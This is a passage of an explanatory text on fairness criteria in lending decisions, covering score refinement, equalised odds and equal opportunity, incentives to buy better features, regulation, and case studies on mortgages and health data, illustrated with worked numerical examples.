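Garg and colleagues use this result to prove another about fairness. Suppose the lender insists on a certain profit and, within that limit, makes the gap between the groups as small as it can. Refining the score within each group never makes the smallest possible gap larger, whether the gap is in acceptance rates, true positive rates or false positive rates. Likewise, if the lender fixes the largest gap it will allow, refining the score never lowers the highest profit it can earn.

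A lender that has only credit records and won't accept more than 600 errors can't narrow the gap, because every rule other than its original one makes more errors than that. Once it also has the rent records, it can close the gap and make only 400 errors.

For equal opportunity, the proof holds each group's true positive rate fixed and shows that the lender can reach it by accepting fewer people. Before the rent records, accepting 300 Green repayers meant also accepting 200 defaulters. Now the lender can accept everyone with two good records and three eighths of those whose only good record is for rent, again accepting 300 repayers but only about 63 defaulters. The lender is better off, with the true positive rates unchanged.

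The theorem is about the best rule for a stated aim. A lender that wants only profit may use a refined score in a way that widens the gap, so Garg and colleagues advise decision makers to include every goal they care about in the calculation. They also note that better information can show that fewer people in a group qualify than the old score suggested.

This argument depends on calibration. A lender could make its scores look more precise by adding a random number to each one, but they would no longer be calibrated. If calibrated scores separate people who used to have the same score, those people must differ in how often they repay. Garg and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on lenders that underestimate a group. Such a lender may benefit from accepting people whose scores would lead it to refuse them, which calibration rules out.

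The refinement also has to hold within each group. Garg and colleagues describe a population in which one person in nine belongs to a minority. The old score is 0.25 or 0.75 for everyone. The new score is 0.125 or 0.875 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority. People who used to score 0.75 still average 0.75, so the new score refines the old one across the whole population, but the lender can no longer tell members of the minority apart.

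Garg and colleagues build a refinement by combining two calibrated scores. They group people by their pair of scores and give each group its repayment rate as a new score, as in the table of Green applicants. A new yes-or-no feature becomes a score in the same way. A good rent record scores 0.8 and a poor one 0.2, because those are the shares of people with each record who repay.

They also calculate the minimum amount by which a new feature must raise information content. Green applicants with good rent records have an average credit score of 0.512, but 80% of them repay, a difference of 0.288. The difference is the same for green applicants with poor rent records. The minimum rise is therefore 4 × 0.288², or 0.33, and the actual rise is 0.34. A feature that only repeated the credit record would have a difference of zero.

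### Why the shared region can only grow

On the ROC plot, the same conclusion holds whatever the lender is trying to achieve. A lender with both records can ignore the rent record, so it can still reach every point in Green's old triangle, and it can also reach new ones. As the lender lowers its threshold, Green's curve now passes through (0.08, 0.48), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.52, 0.92), and it is never below Blue's.

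Equalised odds limits the lender to points that both groups can reach. That region used to be Green's triangle, with its tip at (0.4, 0.6). It is now Blue's triangle, which has its tip at (0.2, 0.8) and three times the area.

The argument works for any groups and any feature. Adding a feature can enlarge a group's region but can't shrink it, so the area the groups' regions share can't shrink either. The lowest cost at which the lender can satisfy equalised odds therefore can't rise. The same reasoning applies to equal opportunity.

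The statistician David Blackwell gave this idea its general form in the 1950s. One source of information is at least as good as a second for every decision if and only if scrambling the first could produce the second. Discarding the rent record is a simple form of scrambling.

The result assumes that the lender knows the true repayment rates. A lender that estimates them from a small sample may do worse with more features. The result also concerns only what the lender could do. If nothing requires the lender to equalise error rates, it may choose a point for each group that widens the gap in error rates.

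### Limits set by the data and by the model

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, used Blackwell's work to measure how much of a fairness problem comes from the data, which they called "aleatoric" discrimination, and how much comes from choices in building the model, which they called "epistemic" discrimination. They measured the aleatoric part by the highest accuracy any classifier could reach under a fairness criterion with the same features and unlimited data. They measured the epistemic part by the difference between that limit and a real classifier's accuracy.

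With credit records alone, the lender can get at most 60% of its 2,000 decisions right under equalised odds. It already reaches that limit, so its problem is entirely aleatoric. Adding the rent record raises the limit to 80%. For the Red and Grey applicants, group and employment both predict repayment. A lender that post-processed a yes-or-no classifier based on group got 50% of those decisions right, but it could have got 80% right by using employment, which it already knew. That shortfall of 30 percentage points is epistemic, and the lender can recover it without a new feature.

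Checking every possible classifier would be impossible, so Wang and colleagues search over error rates instead. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, eight numbers describe how often each group gets each decision for each outcome. Blackwell's conditions determine which sets of eight numbers are possible with the available features. Without those conditions, the calculated limit on accuracy was close to 100% however strict the fairness requirement, because the calculation ignored how well the features could predict the outcome.

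Wang and colleagues compared the limit with five existing methods, including the one by Hardt and colleagues, on census income and COMPAS data. The best methods came close to the limit on both, and also on data about German loans and American school pupils. They conclude that there is little left to gain from inventing new fairness algorithms for such datasets. A 2022 survey they cite counted nearly 400 existing algorithms.

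To make the data worse for one group, they then erased each feature in the census data with a probability of 10% for men and 10%, 50% or 70% for women. In the COMPAS data, they used the same probabilities for white and Black defendants respectively. They filled each gap with the most common value of that feature. As more of one group's data was erased, the limit fell. The fairness method they tested still reduced the disparities, but it lowered accuracy for everyone much more than before.

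This experiment reverses the rent-record example and uses real datasets, but the missing values were artificial, and filling them with the most common value is crude. Wang and colleagues also tested on their training data, which removed the effects of a limited sample.

In this work, "aleatoric" covers both pure chance and missing information that somebody could collect. Wang and colleagues suggest using their limit to guide data collection.

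*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends the limit to every decision rule that uses a given set of features, and to a wide range of fairness measures. It shows that the best available trade-offs depend on the population, on what the decision maker and the people affected stand to gain or lose, and on the fairness measure, but not on the design of the algorithm. Altering the data, the training or the finished decisions therefore can't get past the limit. To find it, a lender only needs to know how the chances of repayment are spread within each group. A new feature changes this spread. For Green applicants, it replaces chances of 60% and 40% with the four in the table.

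*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) examines when equalised odds must make predictions less useful. Suppose that every outcome occurs in every group and that, among people with the same outcome, the features other than the group are unrelated to it. Xu proves that a prediction that satisfies equalised odds can then be no more informative than the best prediction that leaves the group out. The Red and Grey applicants meet these conditions. The lender makes 100 errors using both group and employment, but under equalised odds it makes at least 200, the number it makes with employment alone. To make fewer errors while satisfying equalised odds, it needs another feature.

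In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) identifies three sources of disparity that closely match those of Chen and colleagues: outcomes that nobody can predict perfectly, limited data, and models too simple for one of the groups. The result on limited data shows that, even without noise, the ratio between the groups' errors can't be guaranteed to average less than a quarter. Equal errors have a ratio of 1, so this does not prove that the groups' errors must differ.

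The result on unpredictable outcomes shows that if every group must have the same error rate, the overall error rate can't be lower than the best rate achievable for the group that is hardest to predict. For Green applicants, that rate is 40% with only credit records, which means at least 800 errors among the lender's 2,000 applicants. Adding rent records lowers it to 20%, or at least 400 errors. Than points out that adjusting thresholds may not overcome such limits, and suggests richer features, more data on poorly covered groups or more flexible models.

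## Why the criteria give decision makers a reason to seek better features

Rent records would halve the lender's errors on Green applicants, but the lender will buy them only if they save more than they cost. Hardt, Price and Srebro argue that their criteria make the records more worth buying.

### The argument

A lender that only wants profit can keep predicting poorly for a group. It refuses many members who would have repaid, and if the group is small, identifying them may cost more than their loans would earn. Hardt and colleagues think a lender that ignores race has little more reason to improve its predictions. Under equal opportunity, the lender must accept the same share of repayers from every group, and where it can't tell repayers from defaulters, it has to accept more of both. Hardt and colleagues describe this as transferring the "burden of uncertainty" to the decision maker,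 who, unlike applicants, can invest in better prediction.

The criteria also change which features are worth having. Hardt and colleagues want lenders to look for features that bear directly on the outcome rather than ones that predict it through group membership. Their slides for a 2016 talk also list data on minority groups among the things the criteria encourage lenders to collect.

In the example of the Red and Grey applicants, employment records don't help a lender that can decide by group membership alone, but a lender that must satisfy either criterion can use them to cut its errors from 500 to 200.

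Hardt and colleagues, who treat post-processing as a last resort, did not model how much a lender would invest.

### What the rent record is worth

The value of the rent record depends on how many errors the lender would make without it.

| | Errors with credit records only | Errors with rent records added | Errors saved | Value at $100 an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 600 | 400 | 200 | $20,000 |
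| Equal opportunity | 650 | 400 | 250 | $25,000 |
| Equalised odds | 800 | 400 | 400 | $40,000 |

If the records cost $22,000, an unconstrained lender would lose $2,000 by buying them. A lender would gain $3,000 under equal opportunity and $18,000 under equalised odds, so only a constrained lender would buy them.

With rent records, the lender makes 400 errors under every rule, because its most accurate decisions then satisfy both criteria. The criteria therefore increase the incentive to get the records by exactly the number of errors that post-processing adds when the lender doesn't have the records, which is 50 or 200. Demographic parity adds no incentive here, since the lender already accepts half of each group.

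The criteria also change the decision only within a range of prices. Below $20,000, every lender buys. Above $25,000, equal opportunity is not enough to make a lender buy, and above $40,000, neither criterion is.

### Small groups

Suppose that only 100 Green applicants apply, alongside the 1,000 Blue ones. Using the rent records now prevents 20 errors with no constraint, 25 under equal opportunity and 220 under equalised odds. In the first two cases, all the prevented errors are on Green applicants, so their number shrinks with the group. Under equalised odds, the lender has to classify all 1,000 Blue applicants as badly as the Green ones, and 200 of the 220 prevented errors are on Blue applicants. Hardt and colleagues make the general point that, under equalised odds, the loss from predicting a small group badly is not proportional to the group's size.

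How much this matters depends on how the supplier charges. At $22 an applicant, records for 100 people cost $2,200, and a lender under equal opportunity still gains by buying them. But if the expense is mostly a contract and new software, and the price stays at $22,000, a lender under equalised odds just breaks even, and one under equal opportunity gains far less than it pays.

Elzayn and Fish (2019), in *The Effects of Competition and Regulation on Fairness in Data-Driven Markets*, modelled a similar problem. A monopolist buys training data separately for each group, and people use its product less if it makes more errors for their group. The firm earns the most when each group's error is

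ε = (*q* × γ / (μ × β))^(1/(*q* + 1)).

Here ε is the excess error, meaning the error above the lowest that this type of model can achieve, μ is the size of the group, β is how strongly errors put people off, and γ reflects the cost of data. If excess error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, *q* is 2. In that case, a group one tenth as large as another, but otherwise the same, has about 2.2 times the excess error.

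Competition between two firms with the same costs raises the ratio from 2.2 to 3.2 when they divide each group's customers according to the firms' error rates. The ratio stops depending on group size only if every customer goes to whichever firm is even slightly more accurate, which Elzayn and Fish consider extremely unrealistic.

They then consider two ways of regulating the monopolist. If the regulator requires equal errors, the small group's excess error in this example falls from 2.2 to 1.2 times the large group's original level, but the large group's error also rises to 1.2 times that level. If the regulator caps every group's error at 1.2 times that level, the small group gains just as much and the large group loses nothing. The monopolist loses profit either way, and it still loses a fixed share as the small group shrinks towards nothing, much as the lender's 200 extra Blue errors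 remain no matter how few Green people apply.

This supports the claim that markets neglect small groups and that regulation can change what firms invest in. But the firm in the model buys data on more people, not more facts about each person. The model also assumes that customers want accurate predictions, and an applicant who would default does not. The poster for the work, *The Effects of Competition and Regulation on Error Inequality in Data-Driven Markets* (2019), lists speech recognition and search as suitable markets and excludes loans and insurance.

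### Gaps that no purchase can close

The calculation for the rent records assumes that the lender can buy the information it lacks. For American mortgage applicants, Blattner and Nelson attributed only about half of the gap in accuracy to what the credit files contained. If no data for sale predicts Green repayment any better, a lender under equalised odds makes 200 extra errors with every 2,000 applicants indefinitely, and cannot reduce them by buying data.

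*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, notes that levelling down is then the only way to achieve equality, but it also cites cases in which researchers improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data. A regulator would need to know which situation a lender is in before relying on the incentive, and the lender has little reason to find out until the constraint applies.

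### When spending helps the better-predicted group more

In *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion from Hardt and colleagues. Fu and colleagues model a firm that decides how much effort to put into learning and then sets its thresholds. They prove that the firm never puts in more effort under equal opportunity than under a rule that imposes one threshold on everybody.

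An example with their formulas shows why. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 loan applicants, half of whom would repay. A repaid loan earns the lender $100 and a default loses $150. In the "regular" group, the scores of repayers are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, and those of defaulters between 0 and 0.6. In the "protected" group, the ranges are 0.2 to 1 and 0 to 0.8, so they overlap more.

The best single threshold is 0.6. It accepts 333 repayers and no defaulters from the regular group, and 250 repayers and 125 defaulters from the protected group. To satisfy equal opportunity, the firm must lower the protected group's threshold until it accepts 333 repayers there too. This adds 83 repayers and 83 defaulters and costs the firm about $4,200. With half the effort, the scores would overlap more in both groups, and equal opportunity would cost only about $700.

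The more the firm learns, the more it must pay to equalise the groups, which Fu and colleagues compare to a "tax" on learning. In risky markets, the less accurate algorithm leads the firm to raise its thresholds, so both groups can end up with fewer loans than under a single threshold. The conclusion also holds in a version of the model where approving more people from a group improves later predictions about that group.

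The result depends on the assumption that the firm chooses one level of effort for both groups, and that this effort always separates repayers from defaulters faster in the regular group. This rules out buying something like rent records, which would improve predictions only for the group that needs better ones.

If the firm could make the protected group's scores as accurate as the regular group's, the same formulas would support Hardt and colleagues' argument. The firm would then accept 333 protected repayers and no defaulters. Its profit from that group would rise by about $27,100 under a single threshold and $31,250 under equal opportunity. A fairness rule can thus discourage spending on general accuracy and encourage spending on the worse-predicted group. Fu and colleagues give evidence that algorithms often start out less accurate for one group. On 3,776 applications to the online lender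 Prosper, their best model was 73% accurate for men and 65% for women. But this does not show that further spending has to widen the gap.

### Who pays in the meantime

Under equalised odds, the lender refuses 100 more Blue applicants who would have repaid. It loses the profit on those loans, so it still has a reason to buy better information, but until it does, those applicants go without credit because of a problem they did not cause.

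Under equal opportunity, the 150 extra loans to Green applicants who will default may hurt the borrowers too. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that too many loans to people who can't repay can lower a group's average credit score.

People may also respond to how much a decision rewards them for being reliable. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, equal error rates give people who differ only by group the same incentive to behave well. Before either criterion is applied, a Blue person who would repay is 60 percentage points more likely to get a loan than one who wouldn't, and the difference for a Green person is 20 points. Equalised odds reduces Blue's reward to 20 points. Equal opportunity keeps Blue's at 60 but reduces Green's to 10, because the lender accepts many more Green defaulters.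 With rent records, the reward is 60 points for both groups.

### When somebody else builds the classifier

Hardt and colleagues assume that the decision maker can improve the prediction, but often a different firm built the classifier. American fair lending law, for instance, applies to lenders but not to companies that sell credit scores.

Luan and colleagues model this split in medicine. A 2024 US rule bars healthcare providers that receive federal funds from using clinical algorithms in discriminatory ways, so liability falls on an algorithm's users and generally not on its developer. In the model, an AI firm chooses how accurate its tool is for each of two patient groups, and accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group. A physician then decides when to consult the tool. If the tool is less accurate for disadvantaged patients, the physician is liable for following a wrong recommendation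 about one of them.

Suppose the tool is right for 80% of disadvantaged patients, and the net cost of consulting it is a tenth of the benefit of the right treatment. Without liability, the physician consults it whenever they think a treatment has between a 30% and 70% chance of being the right one. If the expected liability for a wrong recommendation is half as large as that benefit, the range shrinks to between 40% and 60%. Disadvantaged patients then get less help from the tool, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

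The firm earns a fee for each use, so as liability rises it eventually shifts spending towards the disadvantaged group, and beyond some point it makes the tool equally accurate for everyone. Use for disadvantaged patients therefore falls at first and then recovers. This supports the idea that pressure on the user can lead the developer to improve the tool, but only if the pressure is strong, since weak pressure mostly reduces use. Luan and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give such enforcement low priority.

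They also find that requiring equal accuracy outright can harm both groups. The firm often lowers accuracy substantially for the advantaged group and raises it only modestly for the other, and physicians who are paid for each use consult the tool too often. If using the tool harmed physicians' reputations enough to outweigh the payment, physicians would have no reason to overuse it, and disadvantaged patients would gain from the requirement.

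Responsibility can also be split within one company. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how American lenders test for discrimination. Many said that the staff who build models are kept separate from the staff who test them. One engineer said that modellers would be told only that they had to change a model, and would not see the test results that could help them work out how.

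### Leaving the market

A rule about decisions covers only people who apply. A lender could close its branches in Green neighbourhoods and stop advertising there, and it would then have no decisions about Green applicants to compare with its decisions about Blue applicants.

Suppose that a repaid loan earns $100 and a default loses $100, which fits the earlier price of $100 an error. The lender's profit is then:

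| | 1,000 Green applicants | 100 Green applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds, credit records only | $20,000 | $11,000 |
| Equalised odds, rent records added (before paying for them) | $60,000 | $33,000 |
| Equal opportunity, credit records only | $35,000 | $30,500 |
| Serving only Blue applicants | $30,000 | $30,000 |

With 1,000 Green applicants and a price of $22,000, a lender under equalised odds does best to buy the records, which leaves it with $38,000. If the records cost more than $30,000, it would do better to stop serving Green applicants. With 100 Green applicants, that limit falls to $3,000. Equalised odds gives the lender the strongest reason to abandon small groups, although it seemed to protect them best. Equal opportunity gives a weaker reason to buy the records, but in this example it never makes abandoning Green applicants the better choice.

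Other laws can block this exit. Black and colleagues describe the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 as a way to make sure mortgage lenders serve low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods. Another safeguard is a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which US regulators targeted in 2026 along with other protections, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*.

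The same problem arises for firms that produce data. Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani (2025), in *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market*, modelled a marketplace that requires sellers to produce balanced data on different groups. When the data are worth little for every group, the requirement can drive out all the sellers, leaving the groups it was meant to help with less data and lower accuracy. In a large market, the cost becomes a negligible share of what participants earn. Their sellers, like the monopolist in Elzayn and Fish's model, add more people to the data rather than more features, but fixed costs matter for features too, so a requirement to add features is safer where there is enough business to pay for them.

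### Complying on paper

Black and colleagues found that legal pressure makes lenders act. Every participant from a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending, and one lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Inspections by regulators worried lenders more than lawsuits did.

But the pressure rarely led lenders to look for new features. Most participants said their main remedy was to remove one feature at a time and retrain the model. The lender in the example has only one feature to remove. Business managers usually decided whether to adopt a fairer model, and could reject one that cost too much. Some firms accepted no loss of accuracy.

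Other lenders focused on documents justifying a disparity to the regulator. One firm often skipped testing because its models used standard credit data, and its lawyer wasn't sure what the firm would change. A memo costs far less than $22,000, so a lender whose memo satisfies an inspector has no reason to buy rent records. The interviews predate recent changes in federal policy and did not include smaller lenders, so current practice may differ.

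### Whether anyone enforces the criteria

Fu and colleagues point out that equal opportunity is a proposal, not a law, in the United States, and that group-specific thresholds would conflict with the ban on treating people differently by group. The closest legal idea is disparate impact, which covers neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group without sufficient justification. Black and colleagues report that lenders test for it with measures such as the ratio of acceptance rates and the difference in average scores. The lender accepts Blue and Green applicants at the same rate and gives them the same average score, so it would pass both tests, and neither would give it a reason to buy rent records.

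Even these tests now have less regulatory backing. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has stopped using disparate impact to supervise and enforce fair lending laws. Its new rule, in force since July 21, 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently held that the Act does cover it, and that the rule doesn't settle the question.

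Advocacy groups and private companies had sued by early June, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another suit on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

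*Fairness under Competition* shows that a market can violate equal opportunity even when every lender in it satisfies the criterion, depending on how closely the lenders' decisions match. Suppose two lenders each accept 80% of repayers in both groups. If their mistakes about Blue applicants are unrelated, 96% of Blue repayers can get a loan from at least one of them. If both judge Green applicants from the same rent records and make the same mistakes, only 80% of Green repayers can. Since each lender already satisfies equal opportunity, the criterion gives neither a further reason to look for better features.

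States are trying to fill the gap. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

Better features can sometimes avoid that conflict. A lender that has only credit records and may not consider an applicant's group can equalise its error rates only by ignoring the records, and it then makes 1,000 errors. If rent records predicted repayment equally well for Blue and Green applicants, the lender could accept everyone with a good rent record and satisfy equalised odds with 400 errors.

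## When additional information fails to narrow the gap, or widens it

The rent record closed the gap because it separated Green repayers from Green defaulters. Suppose the lender instead buys a sharper credit record that covers only Blue applicants and is favorable for 90% of Blue repayers and 10% of Blue defaulters. Blue errors fall from 200 to 100 and total errors from 600 to 500, while Green applicants get the same decisions as before. The gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates both grow from 0.2 to 0.3. The lender now refuses Green repayers at four times the rate of Blue repayers, up from twice the rate.

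### What the Blue-only record is worth

| | Errors without it | Errors with it | Errors saved | Errors the rent record saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 600 | 500 | 100 | 200 |
| Equal opportunity | 650 | 575 | 75 | 250 |
| Equalised odds | 800 | 800 | 0 | 400 |

Under equalised odds, the record is useless because Green's triangle still limits both groups. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use the record, but it must also raise Green's true positive rate to 0.9. To do this, it accepts every Green applicant with a good record and three quarters of those with a poor one. The accepted applicants include 425 of the 500 Green defaulters. Blue errors fall to 100, but Green errors rise from 450 to 475.

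If the record costs $8,000 and each error costs $100, an unconstrained lender would buy the record, but a lender under either criterion would not. The criteria therefore create the incentive that Hardt and colleagues describe, but they also make information about the well-predicted group less valuable to the lender.

Because the record refines Blue's old score, it can't increase the number of errors needed to equalise the true positive rates. The lender can now equalise them with 575 errors, fewer than the 600 it made when the gap was 0.2. A lender that only wants to minimise errors will make 500 and leave Green's rate unchanged. The effect on the gap depends on which group the feature is informative about and whether anything obliges the lender to share the benefit.

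### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Design*, identified the property of a set of features that determines whether greater equality has to make everybody worse off. They describe each decision rule by a pair of numbers, the error rate in each group. One pair beats another if neither group's error rate is higher, the gap between the groups is no larger, and at least one of these three numbers is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the pairs that no available pair beats. People may choose different points depending on whether they want the fewest errors overall, care about the worse-off group or care mostly about the gap, but each can find their best choice on the frontier.

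The shape of the frontier depends on which group has the lower error rate when each group's best rule is applied to everyone. If it is the same group under both rules, the features are group-skewed. The credit record is skewed towards Blue, because accepting people with good records is the best rule for both groups and gives error rates of 0.2 for Blue and 0.4 for Green. If the lender may not consider the applicant's group, it can narrow this gap only by relying less on the records. Replacing half of its decisions with coin tosses gives error rates of 0.35 and 0.45, and ignoring the records altogether gives 0.5 and 0.5. Each step narrows the gap but raises both error rates. All these points are on the frontier, so a person who puts enough weight on the gap can consistently prefer any of them to the original rule.

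Features are group-balanced if each group has a lower error rate than the other under the rule that is best for it. Suppose the lender has no credit records but knows which applicants have stayed at one address for several years. Among Blue applicants, 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have stayed. Many Green applicants earn good wages in jobs that require them to move, so only 40% of Green repayers have stayed, compared with 60% of Green defaulters. Accepting only applicants who stayed gives error rates of 0.2 for Blue and 0.6 for Green. Accepting only those who moved gives 0.8 for Blue and 0.4 for Green.

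Mixing these two rules lowers one group's error rate only by raising the other's. One mixture gives both groups an error rate of 0.5, so the lender can reach equality without making both groups worse off. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that when features are balanced, no degree of concern for equality can justify a rule that raises both groups' error rates. Such a rule can be justified when features are skewed, provided that the fairest available rule is not already the best one for either group.

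This gives a reason to seek new features besides reducing errors. Levelling down is defensible only when the inputs are skewed, so a feature that balances them removes the justification for it. The rent record balances the inputs for Green applicants, because both groups then have an error rate of 0.2 under their best rules, whereas the Blue-only record increases the skew.

### When banning an input is a mistake

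The person who is concerned about the gap often doesn't choose the rule. Liang and colleagues also model a regulator who controls only what a lender may see, while the lender picks the most accurate rule for the information it gets. The regulator can ban an input, blur it, or pass it on unchanged.

Banning credit records can be the right choice for a regulator who cares only about the gap in error rates. If the lender sees the records but not group membership, it will choose error rates of 0.2 for Blue applicants and 0.4 for Green. Without the records, both error rates are 0.5, which closes the gap, but the lender makes 300 fewer correct decisions for Blue applicants and 100 fewer for Green.

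The case for this ban disappears if the regulator can treat the two groups' records differently. It could pass on Green records intact and reverse one Blue record in three, so that good appears as poor and the other way round. Their formula for the share of Blue records to leave intact is

(0.8 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 2/3,

where 0.8 is Blue's error rate under the worst possible rule, 0.4 is Green's under its best rule and 0.2 is Blue's under its best. Both groups then have an error rate of 0.4, which is better for everyone than the 0.5 that the ban achieves. The lender ends up making the same decisions as it does after post-processing for equalised odds. Full disclosure is better still unless the regulator cares more about a point of the gap than about a point of Blue's error rate.

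Liang and colleagues prove two general results of this kind, on the condition that each group's best rule is at least as useful to the lender as having no information. Both hold for every regulator in a broad class, whatever weight it gives to fairness. First, if the regulator can take group membership into account, it can do better by releasing some of the information in any other input than by banning that input, provided the input would change at least one decision in each group. Second, if the remaining features are strictly balanced, as the address record is, the regulator can do better by releasing some information about group membership than by banning it. Simply lifting the ban is not necessarily an improvement, since here it would bring back the gap of 0.2. A real regulator would need the authority and the technical means to blur one group's records, and would have to defend doing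 so.

### Two health datasets

To see which kind of feature occurs in practice, Liang and colleagues examined two widely used health datasets. The first covers 48,784 patients and 149 features, including chronic illnesses, medication and past costs. The task was to predict who would have more than six active chronic illnesses in the following year. The best model for Black patients misclassified 4.2% of Black patients and 1.9% of white patients. The best model for white patients misclassified 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of white patients. Both models had a lower error rate for white patients, so the features are skewed, and a statistical test confirmed this. Among linear models, narrowing the gap almost always meant making worse predictions for both groups.

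They suggest that the features may predict illness better for white patients, but different base rates could also explain the gap, as they could for men's and women's incomes in the census data. Predicting that nobody will be so ill would be wrong for about 6% of Black patients and 2% of white patients, a larger gap than either model left.

The second dataset has 101,766 records of hospital stays by people with diabetes, and the task was to predict who would return to hospital. Women and men both had error rates of about 39%, whether the model was the best one for women or for men. Accuracy and equality were almost never in conflict, so there was no fairness argument for making predictions worse. With error rates that high, both groups would gain from better features.

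All these calculations need outcomes for everyone, including the people whom a lender refused. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives a method for cases where some outcomes are missing. When accuracy is measured by wrong decisions and fairness by acceptance rates, a common pairing, the method can check whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put a lender's current rule on the frontier. If none would, it constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This matters in American employment law, for example, where a hiring practice with unequal effects can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer as well. The October 2026 draft contains the theory but does not yet apply it to real data.

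### Uneven gains in mortgage lending

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, measured who gains when lenders get more out of the information they already have. Using 9.4 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013, they predicted which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. They compared logistic regression, the traditional method, with a random forest, which can pick up more complicated patterns. Both models used the same features, so the study doesn't test the effect of adding features, but a better model changes scores much as a new feature does. It spreads estimated risks out around the same average, so some borrowers look safer than before and others riskier.

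The random forest explained about 14% more of the variation in defaults on loans outside its training data. It predicted lower default risk for about 65% of white non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

Fuster and colleagues then simulated a competitive market in which lenders set interest rates according to these predictions. In their 2020 presentation of the results, the random forest raised the share of Black borrowers who could get a loan from 77.7% to 79.3%, and the share of white non-Hispanic borrowers from 90.3% to 91.1%, which narrowed the gap in access by about 0.8 percentage points. But Black borrowers' average interest rate went from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points above that of white non-Hispanic borrowers.

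Part of this increase comes from the newly accepted borrowers, because those who were Black or Hispanic paid about one percentage point more than the market average. But the gap also widened among people both models accepted, where Black and Hispanic borrowers paid about 0.06 points more than white and Asian borrowers under the traditional model and about 0.09 points more under the random forest. Rates also became more varied within each group, most of all among Black borrowers. Whether the better model helped Black and Hispanic borrowers depends on whether one looks at the number of loans or their price, and on which borrowers one considers.

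### Features that mean less, or something else, in one group

A feature can be available for both groups and still be much more informative about one of them. Health spending, for example, predicts medical need better for white patients than for Black patients. A measurement can also be biased in one direction, as when wealthier people get coaching and score higher on a test than equally able people who had none. The address record is a more extreme case, because the same entry predicts a good outcome in one group and a bad outcome in the other.

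Poor measurement can narrow one gap and widen another. Suppose that 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group have savings. Blue applicants' savings records match their credit records exactly, so the decisions about them don't change. Among Green applicants with the same outcome, savings are unrelated to credit records. But 40% of Green repayers and 40% of Green defaulters use banks that don't report to the bureau, so the bureau lists them as having no savings. That leaves 240 Green repayers and 60 Green defaulters with recorded savings, and the most accurate rule for Green applicants accepts exactly those people.

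Errors on Green applicants fall from 400 to 320, so the gap in overall error rates narrows. But the lender now accepts 240 Green repayers instead of 300, and the gap in true positive rates grows from 0.2 to 0.32. If the lender reported only its accuracy, the change would look like an improvement for Green applicants.

The problem is easy to fix if the bureau can distinguish "no savings" from "no information". The lender can then use savings where it has them on file and fall back on the credit record for the other 40%. It accepts 360 Green repayers and 140 defaulters, which gives 280 errors and a true positive rate of 0.72. The gap shrinks to 0.08 without any new measurement, only a separate label for missing data.

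### Features that stand in for the group

Some features predict the outcome mainly because they reveal group membership. In the example of the Red and Grey applicants, a lender that knows only who has a steady job makes 200 errors and satisfies equalised odds. Suppose it then buys postcodes, and every Red applicant lives in one district and every Grey applicant in another. The most accurate rule is now to accept everyone from the Red district and refuse everyone from the Grey one. Errors fall to 100, but the gap in true positive rates rises from zero to one, the largest possible. The 40 Grey repayers with steady jobs, whom the lender used to accept, lose their loans because of where they live.

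The postcode saves an unconstrained lender 100 errors and a lender under equalised odds none, as Hardt and colleagues intended.

Such features are hard to avoid. Liang and colleagues cite research by Marianne Bertrand and Emir Kamenica that used data on what people buy to identify their gender almost perfectly, and their race, income bracket and politics fairly well. Whether an entry is missing can also reveal a person's group. The sharper credit record exists only for Blue applicants, so having one identifies a person as Blue.

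Fuster and colleagues use "triangulation" to mean reconstructing a forbidden feature from permitted ones. Suppose Blue borrowers more often have very high or very low values of some feature, and being Blue predicts default. A linear model can't use this pattern because the high and low values cancel out. A flexible model can assign higher risk to both extremes, and a lender using it will then charge more to anyone with an extreme value.

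In the mortgage data, reconstructing race accounted for little of the improvement. The random forest was only slightly better than a flexible logistic regression at ranking borrowers by how likely they were to be Black or Hispanic (areas under the curve of 0.753 and 0.749), although it did better on some other measures. Fuster and colleagues also gave the traditional model the borrower's race directly, then switched to a random forest. Adding race accounted for less than 8% of the total improvement on each of four measures, and for 9% to 23% when they added it after the switch. They conclude that the random forest improved mainly because it fitted the relation between the permitted features and default more closely. Removing proxies for race would therefore not have prevented the unequal gains, which can arise without any reconstruction of race because the groups differ in income, credit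 score and other features.

### When a model with more features does worse for some people

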